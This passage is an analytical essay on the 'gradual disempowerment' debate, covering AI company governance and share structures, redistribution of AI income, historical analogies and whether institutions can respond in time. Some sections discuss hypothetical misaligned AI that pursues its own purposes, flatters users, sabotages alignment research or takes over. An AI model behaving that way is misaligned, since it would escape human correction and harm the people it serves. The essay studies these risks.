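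State attorneys general supervise American charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. They used this power to obtain several conditions. The Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, and a committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. This is good evidence for the skeptics, because two elected officials changed how a leading AI company is governed by applying ordinary charity law. But they did not obtain a dividend for residents or a say in the Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company.

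Anthropic's initial public offering on November 19, 2026, was the largest on record. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the company's five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, investors, founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | Almost none |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
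| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specific issues |

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at the offering price and Google 13.4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Their combined stake, worth $308 billion, is in class N shares, which carry no votes. The seven founders together own 12.6% but hold a majority of the votes. Any four of them can decide how to cast the votes of the class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

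The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' special share eventually expires if fewer than three founders remain. The trust would then have the most power.

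KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that this arrangement lets Anthropic resist investors who want it to pursue profit at the public's expense. That protection could be valuable, since most investors would like a company to sell more software that replaces workers. But if the founders and the trust judge badly, the public can't vote them out either. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned buyers that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

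### Can ordinary savers buy in?

In a 2025 discussion of Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Duvenaud objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. American law mostly limits shares in private companies to people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million, not counting their home. The rule protects small savers from fraud, but it also has the unintended effect of keeping them out of private AI companies. Savers with index funds, which hold shares in all the large listed companies, had a small indirect stake through Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

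Much of this barrier fell in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, and OpenAI has been preparing to follow. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of its offering for individual investors. British savers could apply too, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Index funds and workplace pensions will probably soon hold the shares for people who never chose to buy them.

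These savers bought in after most of the growth so far. Private investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. At the offering price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it has promised to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some of the increase was new money from investors, but most was profit for existing shareholders. Anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost almost 13% by the end of the first day.

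People without savings gain little from being allowed to buy shares. In the Federal Reserve's figures for 2025, the richest 1% of American households owned about half of all shares and mutual funds, the richest 10% owned about 87%, and the poorer half owned about 1%. These figures leave out workplace pensions, which are spread more evenly, but the poorer half has little of those either. If every household moved 2% of its shares into Anthropic, the richest 1% would own about half of the Anthropic shares bought this way.

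When savers own shares through a fund, the fund's manager usually casts the votes, and a few large managers vote on behalf of tens of millions of people. Some managers now let savers choose a general voting policy, but savers who do this would still be outvoted by Anthropic's founders.

### If only capital earns an income

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that human owners will receive the income from AI even if AI systems earn wages. He expects competition to keep those wages low, because anyone can rent more computers and run more copies. For example, if an AI system costs $10 a day to run and earns $50 a day, people will start more copies until each copy's pay falls to nearly $10. The AI systems can then save almost nothing, while their human customers and the owners of computers get richer. Davidson writes that if AI wages stayed higher, people could tax them at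 more than 50%.

Another participant replied that the same argument would prove that companies can never grow, since competition should also reduce their profits to zero. In practice, some companies keep an advantage for decades and reinvest what they earn. Davidson accepted that wages might stay above the minimum, but expected them to come close to it.

Even if Davidson is right, most people own too little capital to live on. An example with round numbers shows how far redistribution could solve this problem.

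Suppose the poorer half of a country receives 20% of labor income but only 1% of capital income. AI then reduces labor's share of national income from 60% to 10%.

| Income of the poorer half, as a share of all income | Labor share 60% | Labor share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| From labor | 12% | 2% |
| From capital | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Total | 12.4% | 2.9% |

The poorer half has lost 9.5% of national income. Capital now earns 90% of national income, so the government could replace all of that loss by moving about 10.6% of capital income to the poorer half. For comparison, the American federal tax on company profits is already 21%, although companies often pay less.

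The full cost would be higher. If the government paid everyone the same amount, as Alaska does with its dividend, only half of the money would reach the poorer half of the population, so the total payments would have to be about twice as large. Governments would also collect much less tax from wages. If they used to tax all wages at 25%, they would lose revenue equal to 12.5% of national income, and would need to take a further 14% of capital income to keep paying for schools and hospitals. This would still be affordable, particularly if AI makes the economy grow.

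Fast growth could prevent absolute poverty without any tax. If the economy became more than 4.3 times as large, the poorer half would be better off with 2.9% of it than with 12.4% of the old one, provided that land, food and energy did not become much more expensive. Growth would not restore their influence as consumers, which depends on their share of spending.

The main question about a tax on income from AI is who would enact it and keep it. Davidson says people can "easily" tax this income. A country could afford the tax and a tax office could collect it, but that doesn't show that those in power would want to. Other participants also expected practical difficulties, because a company run by AI could disguise what it consumes as a business expense.

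Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, expects a great deal of redistribution if voters keep real control. But like the proponents, he doubts that voters would keep control without economic or military power, and if they lost it, their income would depend on charity. He adds that this charity would cost its givers very little, which is a reason for some hope.

### Would human owners keep up?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that even people who own stock today might slowly end up with a smaller share of total wealth. When technology changes quickly, most new wealth comes from new companies, and the people who build them keep much of it. Owners of old companies benefit only if they move their money to the right new ones in time, and an index fund buys a company only after it has become large.

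Differences in growth compound quickly. Suppose the economy grows by 40% a year, but shares that the public can buy grow in value by 20%. After ten years, the economy is 29 times as large and the shareholders are six times as rich, so their wealth relative to the economy has fallen by almost four-fifths.

Davidson replied that people would not have to rely on index funds, because AI could invest for them, as venture capitalists do for their clients today. He thought this would fail only if the AI were quite seriously misaligned. Duvenaud answered that even a brilliant adviser can't buy shares in private companies if the law forbids the client to own them. Another commenter noted that such laws would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they don't explain why AI systems would pull ahead. Davidson concluded that the laws favor people who are allowed to invest. The 2026 listings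 weaken Duvenaud's point for the largest companies, but the next important company will probably also grow fastest while it is still private.

In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud compared future shareholders to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet other people made most of the new fortunes. But many landowners did better than he suggests, prospering for most of the nineteenth century because they owned coal and the ground under growing cities. Their incomes fell mainly after the 1870s, when cheap American grain reduced farm rents, and heavier inheritance taxes followed. Owning something a new economy needs can therefore protect a group for a long time, and may protect it better than owning a business the new economy replaces.

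### Capital in the 22nd century

Most of this debate concerns whether people as a whole will keep up with AI. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask which people will keep up. Their title refers to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), which argued that wealth tends to concentrate because its rate of return is higher than the economy's growth rate. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but may be right about a future with AI.

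Until now, owners of capital have needed workers. If a factory owner keeps buying machines without hiring anyone, the extra machines stand idle, so the return on each new machine falls and workers can ask for higher wages. This limits how far wealth can concentrate. If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, the return does not have to fall, and rich people can reinvest without limit.

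If capital earns 20% a year, a family with $100,000 that lives on $20,000 a year spends its whole return and never gets richer. A family with $100 million that spends $1 million a year grows about 19% richer every year and has more than $3 billion after 20 years. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to increase in this way until nearly everything belongs to the heirs of the people who saved the most. Their first proposal is large inheritance taxes. They also consider taxes on wealth and natural resources and a minimum spending requirement for rich people.

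Many of their critics rejected the premises, and Mowshowitz collects several of these responses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, compared relying on human property law in a world of superintelligent AI to waving an index card at the sea. Kulveit called the belief that private property will always stay sacred and human a way of coping. Mowshowitz added that if AI systems are allowed to own property, they will end up with most of it because they will invest better than people. These objections are serious, but they mostly depend on AI systems disregarding their owners or owning things themselves. They apply less to a world where AI does what its owners want, where existing institutions have the best chance.

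The economist Tom Holden objected to the proposed taxes. In his view, only inequality in consumption matters, and a tax on capital would slow the investment that makes everyone richer. If capital grew by 15% a year instead of 20%, it would be less than half as large after 20 years. He therefore prefers to tax what people spend.

A tax on spending could make living standards quite equal, but it would take almost nothing from a billionaire who lives simply and reinvests everything. That billionaire would still decide which companies and technologies get built. Mowshowitz doesn't mind such inequality in itself, and would happily live on millions a year, without aging, while others owned galaxies. But he concedes that great wealth can turn into political power, which could later threaten that income.

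### What happened to the kings

Kulveit replied to Davidson that owners may receive money in name but have little say over how it is collected or used. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office. It descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century, when he could influence the taxes and spend the money. The office still bears the king's title, but Parliament now decides what to tax and how to spend the money.

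The British king also receives an income tied to property he doesn't direct. The Crown Estate, a collection of land and seabed, belongs to him as monarch, but he can't sell it or decide how to run it. Its profits go to the Treasury, which pays him an amount equal to 12% of them, or £132 million in 2025–26. Duvenaud fears that people will become the same kind of "useless head of state" of a machine economy they don't understand, and that nobody would then have much reason to keep paying them.

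A participant in the discussion objected that kings lost their power largely through violence and the fear of it, rather than gradually and unnoticed. Parliament's supporters fought Charles I in a civil war and beheaded him in 1649. James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that leading politicians had invited, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. British kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. On this reading, the example resembles a violent AI takeover and gives little support to the idea of gradual disempowerment.

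This objection is good for the seventeenth century but weaker for what followed. No British monarch has refused to approve a law since 1708, and over the next two centuries monarchs lost most of their influence over ministers without another civil war. In both stages, other people had more soldiers, money or votes. Owners who depended on AI for their income would be in a similar position only if someone else could take control of it. Davidson asked why they would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit answers that companies and states follow interests of their own, and that the people nominally in charge often serve those interests. The hammer maker, for example, owned his business but dismissed his workers against his own wishes.

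Losing income from property would also do far more harm to people who have no wages, as Duvenaud pointed out.

### A tax, a public fund or shares for everyone

A government can give people a claim on AI's income in several ways, which differ in how hard the claim is to take away and whether it also gives them any control.

A tax can begin small and rise as wages fall, but legislators must keep renewing what it pays for, and they can repeal it. Shares that people own personally are better protected, because confiscating them would alarm every other shareholder, including the richest. However, people who need money can sell their shares. In 1992, Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people immediately sold their vouchers for very little or entrusted them to funds that collapsed, and managers and a small group of businessmen soon controlled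 many of the most valuable companies.

In 2025, the US Congress created "Trump Accounts", which provide $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that hold American shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. This shows that a democracy can spread ownership without waiting for mass unemployment. But at a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to only about $3,400 in 18 years. With about 3.6 million births a year, the program costs roughly $14 billion over four years, about a tenth of the $139 billion that the shares of Anthropic's seven founders were worth at the offering price.

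A much larger proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would move 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that pays every American a dividend, according to The New Republic. The article argues that displaced workers should own the machines that replaced them, because a check can't replace the identity they got from their work. A law that took half of a company's stock without paying for it would face a strong challenge in court, since the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. If the fund had to buy the shares at today's prices, the public would gain only from later growth.

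A public fund that owns shares can vote at company meetings, which people who only receive a monthly payment can't do. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at thousands of company meetings a year. But if Sanders's fund received half of Anthropic's class A shares, four founders could still outvote it. Congress could demand shares with full voting rights, which would give voters some control over what AI companies do as long as elections worked. A government that stopped holding fair elections would also have control over the companies through those shares.

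## What the cases share and where the two sides divide

The table compares the seven cases on the points that matter most for AI.

| Case | The shift | Who responded | Their leverage | Does it depend on others needing them? | Delay | Influence preserved, or its loss compensated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Europe | Machines enriched their owners while most workers had no vote | Workers and part of the elite | Revolt, strikes, military service | Mostly | 76 years from Britain's first Reform Act to its first state pension | Both |
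| Oil states | Oil money replaced taxes | Voters in Norway and Alaska, strikers in Iran and Venezuela | Votes, strikes | Strikes do, votes less so | 7 years from Alaska's sale of drilling rights to its fund | Preserved in Norway, compensated in Alaska |
| Labor policy | Software began to write scripts and assess staff | Writers, unions, legislators | A strike, lobbying | The strike does, the law less so | 10 months from ChatGPT's release to the writers' contract, 46 months to California's law | Partly preserved |
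| Competition law | Google kept rivals out of search | Federal and state governments | A lawsuit | No | 63 months from complaint to remedy | Partly preserved, for buyers and competitors |
| Elections | AI companies built data centers and paid for campaigns | Local voters | Votes, land, electricity | No, if officials obey the result | Just under 4 years from ChatGPT's release | Preserved over buildings |
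| Consumer choice | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o | Subscribers | Cancelling | Yes, OpenAI needed their money | 1 day | Preserved for six months |
| Share ownership | Income may move from workers to owners of AI | Two attorneys general, small investors, Congress | Charity law, savings | Mostly not | 6 years from OpenAI's first for-profit company to the conditions on it | Compensated for people with shares |

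The delays are measured from different kinds of events, so they can be compared only roughly. Among the five current cases, people got results fastest when they could withhold money or work. Votes, statutes and lawsuits took years, but they might still work after human labor is no longer needed. The skeptics' quickest successes therefore depend on leverage that AI could remove. The proponents still have to explain why the slower methods would stop working too.

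None of the responses gave people a say in how quickly AI replaces them. All of them happened while companies and governments still needed most people. The two sides could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about AI, because they answer six further questions differently. Each is a crux, meaning that a clear answer would change one side's conclusion.

### Will institutions still need human work?

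If they will, most of the proponents' argument fails, because governments and companies will keep serving people for the same reasons as before.

Besides comparative advantage, Goldstein and Salib mention the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts toward whatever machines can't make cheaper. Suppose people spend $80 of every $100 on goods and $20 on services they want from a person, such as childcare. AI then cuts the price of goods by 90%. If people buy twice as many goods, they pay $16 for them and have $84 left for services. Human work's share of spending rises from a fifth to more than four-fifths, even though machines make all the goods. Similarly, as farming became more productive, people spent more of their income on doctors and teachers.

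This works only if people keep wanting human services and have the money to pay for them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to share income in a fully automated economy, takes a less hopeful view. It finds it highly plausible that workers would become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI. It leaves open how much unemployment there would be, since some people might work for any wage and robots may take longer to replace manual labor than AI takes to replace mental labor.

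A job doesn't always give a worker leverage. A government has to deal with a strike by power station workers within days, but it could ignore one by massage therapists for years, even if their customers would never accept a robot. So proponents could be right about disempowerment even in a country where almost everyone has a job. The skeptics' argument depends on people doing work that companies and the state can't go without.

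A small amount of such work might be enough, but it would protect people unevenly. If AI replaced everyone except the electricians who maintain data centers, the electricians could demand almost anything. They might use their power to help everyone else, as Iran's oil workers did in 1978, or only to raise their own pay.

### Would votes and rights survive without the leverage behind them?

Proponents think democratic politics and markets would not deal with gradual disempowerment, mainly because of the comparison with oil states. Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison misuses Beblawi's theory of the rentier state, which depends on money from abroad. Beblawi wrote that even a large rent from inside the country would not be enough to create such a state. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on them for revenue. They could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to shut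 down production, much as workers can strike today.

This is a good objection if many people own AI. At present a few companies own the leading systems, so only they could make the threat. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would let ordinary people buy a larger share. But voters would have to win that redistribution before ownership gave them any leverage over the state.

Their second argument uses selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need to stay in power. A dictator with 1,000 coins who needs five generals can give each 200. A president with the same budget who needs 5,000 voters can give each only a fifth of a coin, so a road they can all use is a better way to win them over. In this theory, a leader looks after citizens because they can remove him, whether or not they work. Selectorate theory thus shows that leaders can need citizens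 for political reasons, though proponents often write as if economic need were the only kind.

However, the theory doesn't explain why the president would still need 5,000 voters. If five generals with automated forces could keep him in office after he lost an election, he would be in the same position as the dictator.

A government can also keep holding elections that matter less and less. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. An elite with a vast AI workforce might get around them. A court that takes a year to review a government decision is little use if AI systems make ten thousand decisions in that time and act on all of them. The court could use AI too, but its independence would then depend partly on who supplied the AI.

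*Position* supports its call for early taxes on AI by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The mistake matters because a state can have reasons to provide for its people, as Oman's did, without having any reason to obey them.

Davidson suggests a way to make people's income less dependent on the legislature. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, and the law would require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Unlike Alaskans, they would not have to ask for a new payment every year. A later government could still change the law, and people in financial trouble would push for permission to spend the capital, but taking property from everyone is harder than cutting a payment from the budget.

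The skeptics concede a great deal about AI voters. Goldstein and Salib are worried enough about them to propose several possible rules. A government could deny the vote to AI systems that only serve a particular person, cap the total share of votes that AI systems can cast, or limit how fast they can copy themselves. It could also require some random variation in the copies' political views. Goldstein and Salib expect that countries would have to put many of these rules in their constitutions, where an ordinary majority could not change them.

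That is a lot to ask of existing institutions. The United States last amended its constitution in 1992, when the states finished ratifying a text that Congress had proposed in 1789.

### Do institutions correct one another or fail together?

People who doubt the hypothesis usually say that the state will tax AI companies and support everyone who loses their wages. Asked why the state would do this once it no longer needs its citizens, they point to democratic culture. If AI comes to produce most of the culture, they expect the government or the market to handle it. Kulveit calls this a shell game, because the institution expected to save people is never the one under discussion. Each answer is reasonable, but AI makes all of these institutions less dependent on people at the same time.

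Kulveit and colleagues add that using one institution to repair another shifts the burden instead of removing it. If the state replaces people's wages, they depend on it for income as well as rights, so they lose more if it fails them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) contains a small example of the shell game. It proposes a legal form for companies that AI systems would run and people would own. It answers the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment by pointing out that the returns from automation will have to go somewhere, and says that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment "will be political". Legal scholars can reasonably leave politics to politicians, but *Liberalism Forever*, by Goldstein and Salib, relies partly on broad ownership to keep the state dependent on its citizens. The political remedies for the effects of ownership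 would therefore depend partly on ownership itself.

The charge matters because several defenses are safer than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have an 80% chance of continuing to serve people. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all depend on human labor and fail together when that labor loses its value, the chance is 20%.

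In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggested that if the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, this could also protect people. All three serve people fairly well now, so each could help keep the others that way. People with money would pay for culture that suits them, and people with sensible beliefs would vote to keep their money.

A co-author of the 2025 paper answered that the same connections could also pull all three institutions in the wrong direction. He worried most that people would come to believe they should hand over as much power to AI as they could, as fast as possible. Davidson accepted that economic competition could spread this belief even while people were still rich, but he thought it was better to describe this as pressure to trust misaligned AI than as three institutions dragging one another down.

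Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out countermobilization, the organized resistance that a change provokes among the people it harms. He doubts that a society would slide into disempowerment without at least attempting a serious revolt. He also notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation.

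Jedlička also thinks that people will react to what they expect AI to do, not only to what it has done. He compares this to a bank run, in which a healthy bank fails because its customers believe it will. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before AI could disempower anyone. The upheaval could prevent the forecast from coming true, but it could also bring to power a government that makes things worse.

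His historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He includes the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, to oppose the resisters. If AI-run police could put down a revolt, as Kulveit and colleagues assume, greater public anger would not help much.

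Both sides make claims about a number that nobody has measured, which is how much influence people lose in one round for each point they lost in the round before. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and automation takes away 10. If each point lost lets companies gain another 1.2 points through lobbying in the next round, the losses grow from 10 to 12 to 14.4 and continue until people have no influence left. If opponents win back enough to bring the 1.2 below 1, each loss is smaller than the one before.

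| Points opponents win back for each point lost in the previous round | Each round's loss compared with the last | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | Everything |
| 0.4 | 0.8 times | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 times | 20 |

In the middle row, countermobilization stops the decline, but people still lose half their influence. Even if Jedlička is right that the paper's downward spiral is unrealistic, people could still end up much less powerful than they are now.

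He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. If even one large region kept people in charge, disempowerment would not be global, and other countries could copy what worked. The proponents' best answer is that countries compete as companies do, so a country that adopts AI slowly may fall behind economically and militarily. China is also an awkward example, since the party could keep control of AI without giving ordinary citizens any more influence.

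### Can institutions respond fast enough?

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, managed tasks of about 3.5 minutes. Three years later, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, or about 270 times as long. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

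*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites an older METR estimate that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. At four months per doubling, the tasks would become eight times as long in the year that California needed to replace a vetoed bill with a weaker one, and more than 50,000 times as long over the 63 months of the Google case. The trend may well not last that long, but a law that takes five years to work would have to deal with AI very different from what existed when it was written.

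The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such comparisons are misleading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate what AI can do from how quickly people adopt it. Institutions only have to keep up with adoption. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since companies and regulators will want evidence that it is safe.

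But AI can spread much faster in some jobs and firms than in others. Firms can give a programmer's task to software without rebuilding a factory, and the AI companies can adopt their own products first. Slow adoption by the average firm would give voters more time to protect most jobs, but they would have less time than that to restrain the AI companies, which could become very powerful before most firms had adopted AI.

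Davidson's case for waiting until people know more and have better AI to help them also depends on speed. He adds that people will have an enormous incentive to act if everyone is about to lose everything. *Position* argues for acting early because governments will probably lose their incentive to act.

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a law that a country passes today has a 50% chance of being the right one. If the country waits ten years, it will know enough to raise this to 90%, but voters may no longer be able to pass such a law. If the chance that they lose this ability is 30%, waiting succeeds 63% of the time and is better than acting now. If it is 50%, waiting succeeds only 45% of the time, so acting now is better. The two choices are equally good when the chance of losing this ability is about 44%.

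The answer may differ from law to law. Legislators can correct the rate of a tax on AI later, as long as they still have the power to do so. Waiting makes less sense for rules that protect this power, such as limits on automated police forces.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

After the 2025 paper appeared, Davidson and some of its authors discussed this question on the forum LessWrong. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson says he thinks the convincing versions of the hypothesis either need misaligned AI or end with a small group in control. He therefore sees gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way of thinking about those two risks.

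Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks people could still lose control if an aligned AI does roughly what its developer wants and makes no terrible mistakes when those wishes conflict. He agrees that people would keep control if it does what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. But nobody is close to building that kind of AI, and a company would have little reason to sell it.

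He also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. It might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials would approve decisions they had no real part in. Or it might serve one person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. He expects that both officials and citizens would fight that. Davidson wondered why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official goals, which include protecting its people. This is a fair question, although states run by humans who had sworn to pursue those goals have often neglected them.

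Davidson's strongest point is that the few people at the top would coordinate if truthful AI warned them that they were about to lose power. He adds that their repeated dealings with one another make cooperation easier, and that AI could help them reach an agreement.

One of the paper's authors gave several reasons why they might fail. A leader might accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years and leaves everything to his AI afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. Leaders who want to cooperate may also have no obvious way to divide the benefits. If two countries would gain a total of 100 by slowing down and each insists on 60, both may get nothing. Safer AI may also perform worse, so companies could know how to build it and still not use it.

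Another defender of the paper agreed that truthful AI advisers might be enough to prevent such failures. But advisers can help only people who want to hear the truth, and he asked why political leaders today so often appoint bad advisers when better ones are available.

Davidson then tried to make the best case for the hypothesis himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several competing blocs. Their AI systems don't try to seize power, but the systems use more than 99% of the resources they control for their own purposes. Anyone who refuses to use these systems falls behind. People gradually adopt beliefs that justify this, and most prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. Some sensible people invest their money and keep a little control for a while, but their numbers shrink.

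He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He doubted, among other things, that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. If it were aligned enough to help researchers improve its alignment, each improved version would help them more. If it were misaligned enough to sabotage their work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He conceded that slight misalignment might last if it turned out to be very hard to fix, or if companies chose not to fix it.

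Whether a few people will keep power affects what governments should do. If a few people do, the priority is to limit what any company or president can do with AI. If nobody does, restraining a few powerful people would not be enough, because their successors would face the same competition.

This matters less for whether existing institutions are sufficient. Several participants in the discussion noted that bad rulers have been limited in the damage they do because they need people. Without that limit, a dictator and a slightly misaligned AI would both be more dangerous than they are now. Gradual disempowerment could therefore worsen the two risks that worry Davidson, even if it never removed every human from power.

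### Is it a loss to hand decisions to AI that serves people well?

Davidson thinks the 2025 paper is too quick to treat handing decisions to AI as bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If an AI were wiser and truly acted in their interest, he argues, refusing to let it decide could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. People might even gain control by delegating, in the sense of getting more of what they want. A patient, for example, has more control over her health if she lets a surgeon operate than if she insists on operating on herself.

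*Who's in Charge?* makes a similar distinction about individuals. It does not count deferring to an AI as a problem or a sign of disempowerment in itself. Someone loses nothing important by following a chatbot's correct advice about a tax form, but they may if they let it decide what kind of life is worth living.

The comparison with surgeons also shows what could go wrong. The patient can choose her surgeon, ask for a second opinion, notice whether she feels better and sue if she doesn't. These checks depend on people outside the operating room who understand surgery. Suppose a city lets AI write its budget. In the first year, officials compare its proposals with their own. After 20 years, those officials have retired and nobody has trained replacements. The council could still vote to take back the budget, but it would have no one to write it.

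So even excellent AI could cause relative disempowerment if people lost the ability to judge it or to do without it. Davidson could agree but reply that different AI systems could check one another, and that each person could have one to represent their political interests. That would preserve much more choice than a single system. People would still have to trust that the systems didn't all make the same mistakes. This is a smaller version of the problem of institutions failing together.

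Skeptics disagree about how far to let an AI act on its own judgment. Goldstein and Salib discuss a proposal to let a superintelligent AI work out how society should develop. They would let it recommend policies and defend them in public, but give it no special authority to carry them out. They admit that it might then have little effect, because people might reject its ideas. Davidson would be more willing to let an AI act on its own judgment once there was strong evidence that it was aligned.

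The difference between the two sides would shrink if AI became extremely persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues have already found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. A system that could win any public argument would not need the authority to overrule voters, because they would vote for what it recommended. Goldstein and Salib's safeguard would then cause a short delay when the system was right and might not stop it when it was wrong.

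When someone in the LessWrong discussion called the gradual disempowerment hypothesis "indefinite pessimism", one of its defenders replied that this was partly fair, because it wasn't clear what could make its proponents happy about the long-term future, even in principle. If AI made better decisions about, say, medical research or road safety, keeping people in charge could mean that some people die who could have lived. Anyone who still wants people to make those decisions has to say how many such deaths they would accept.
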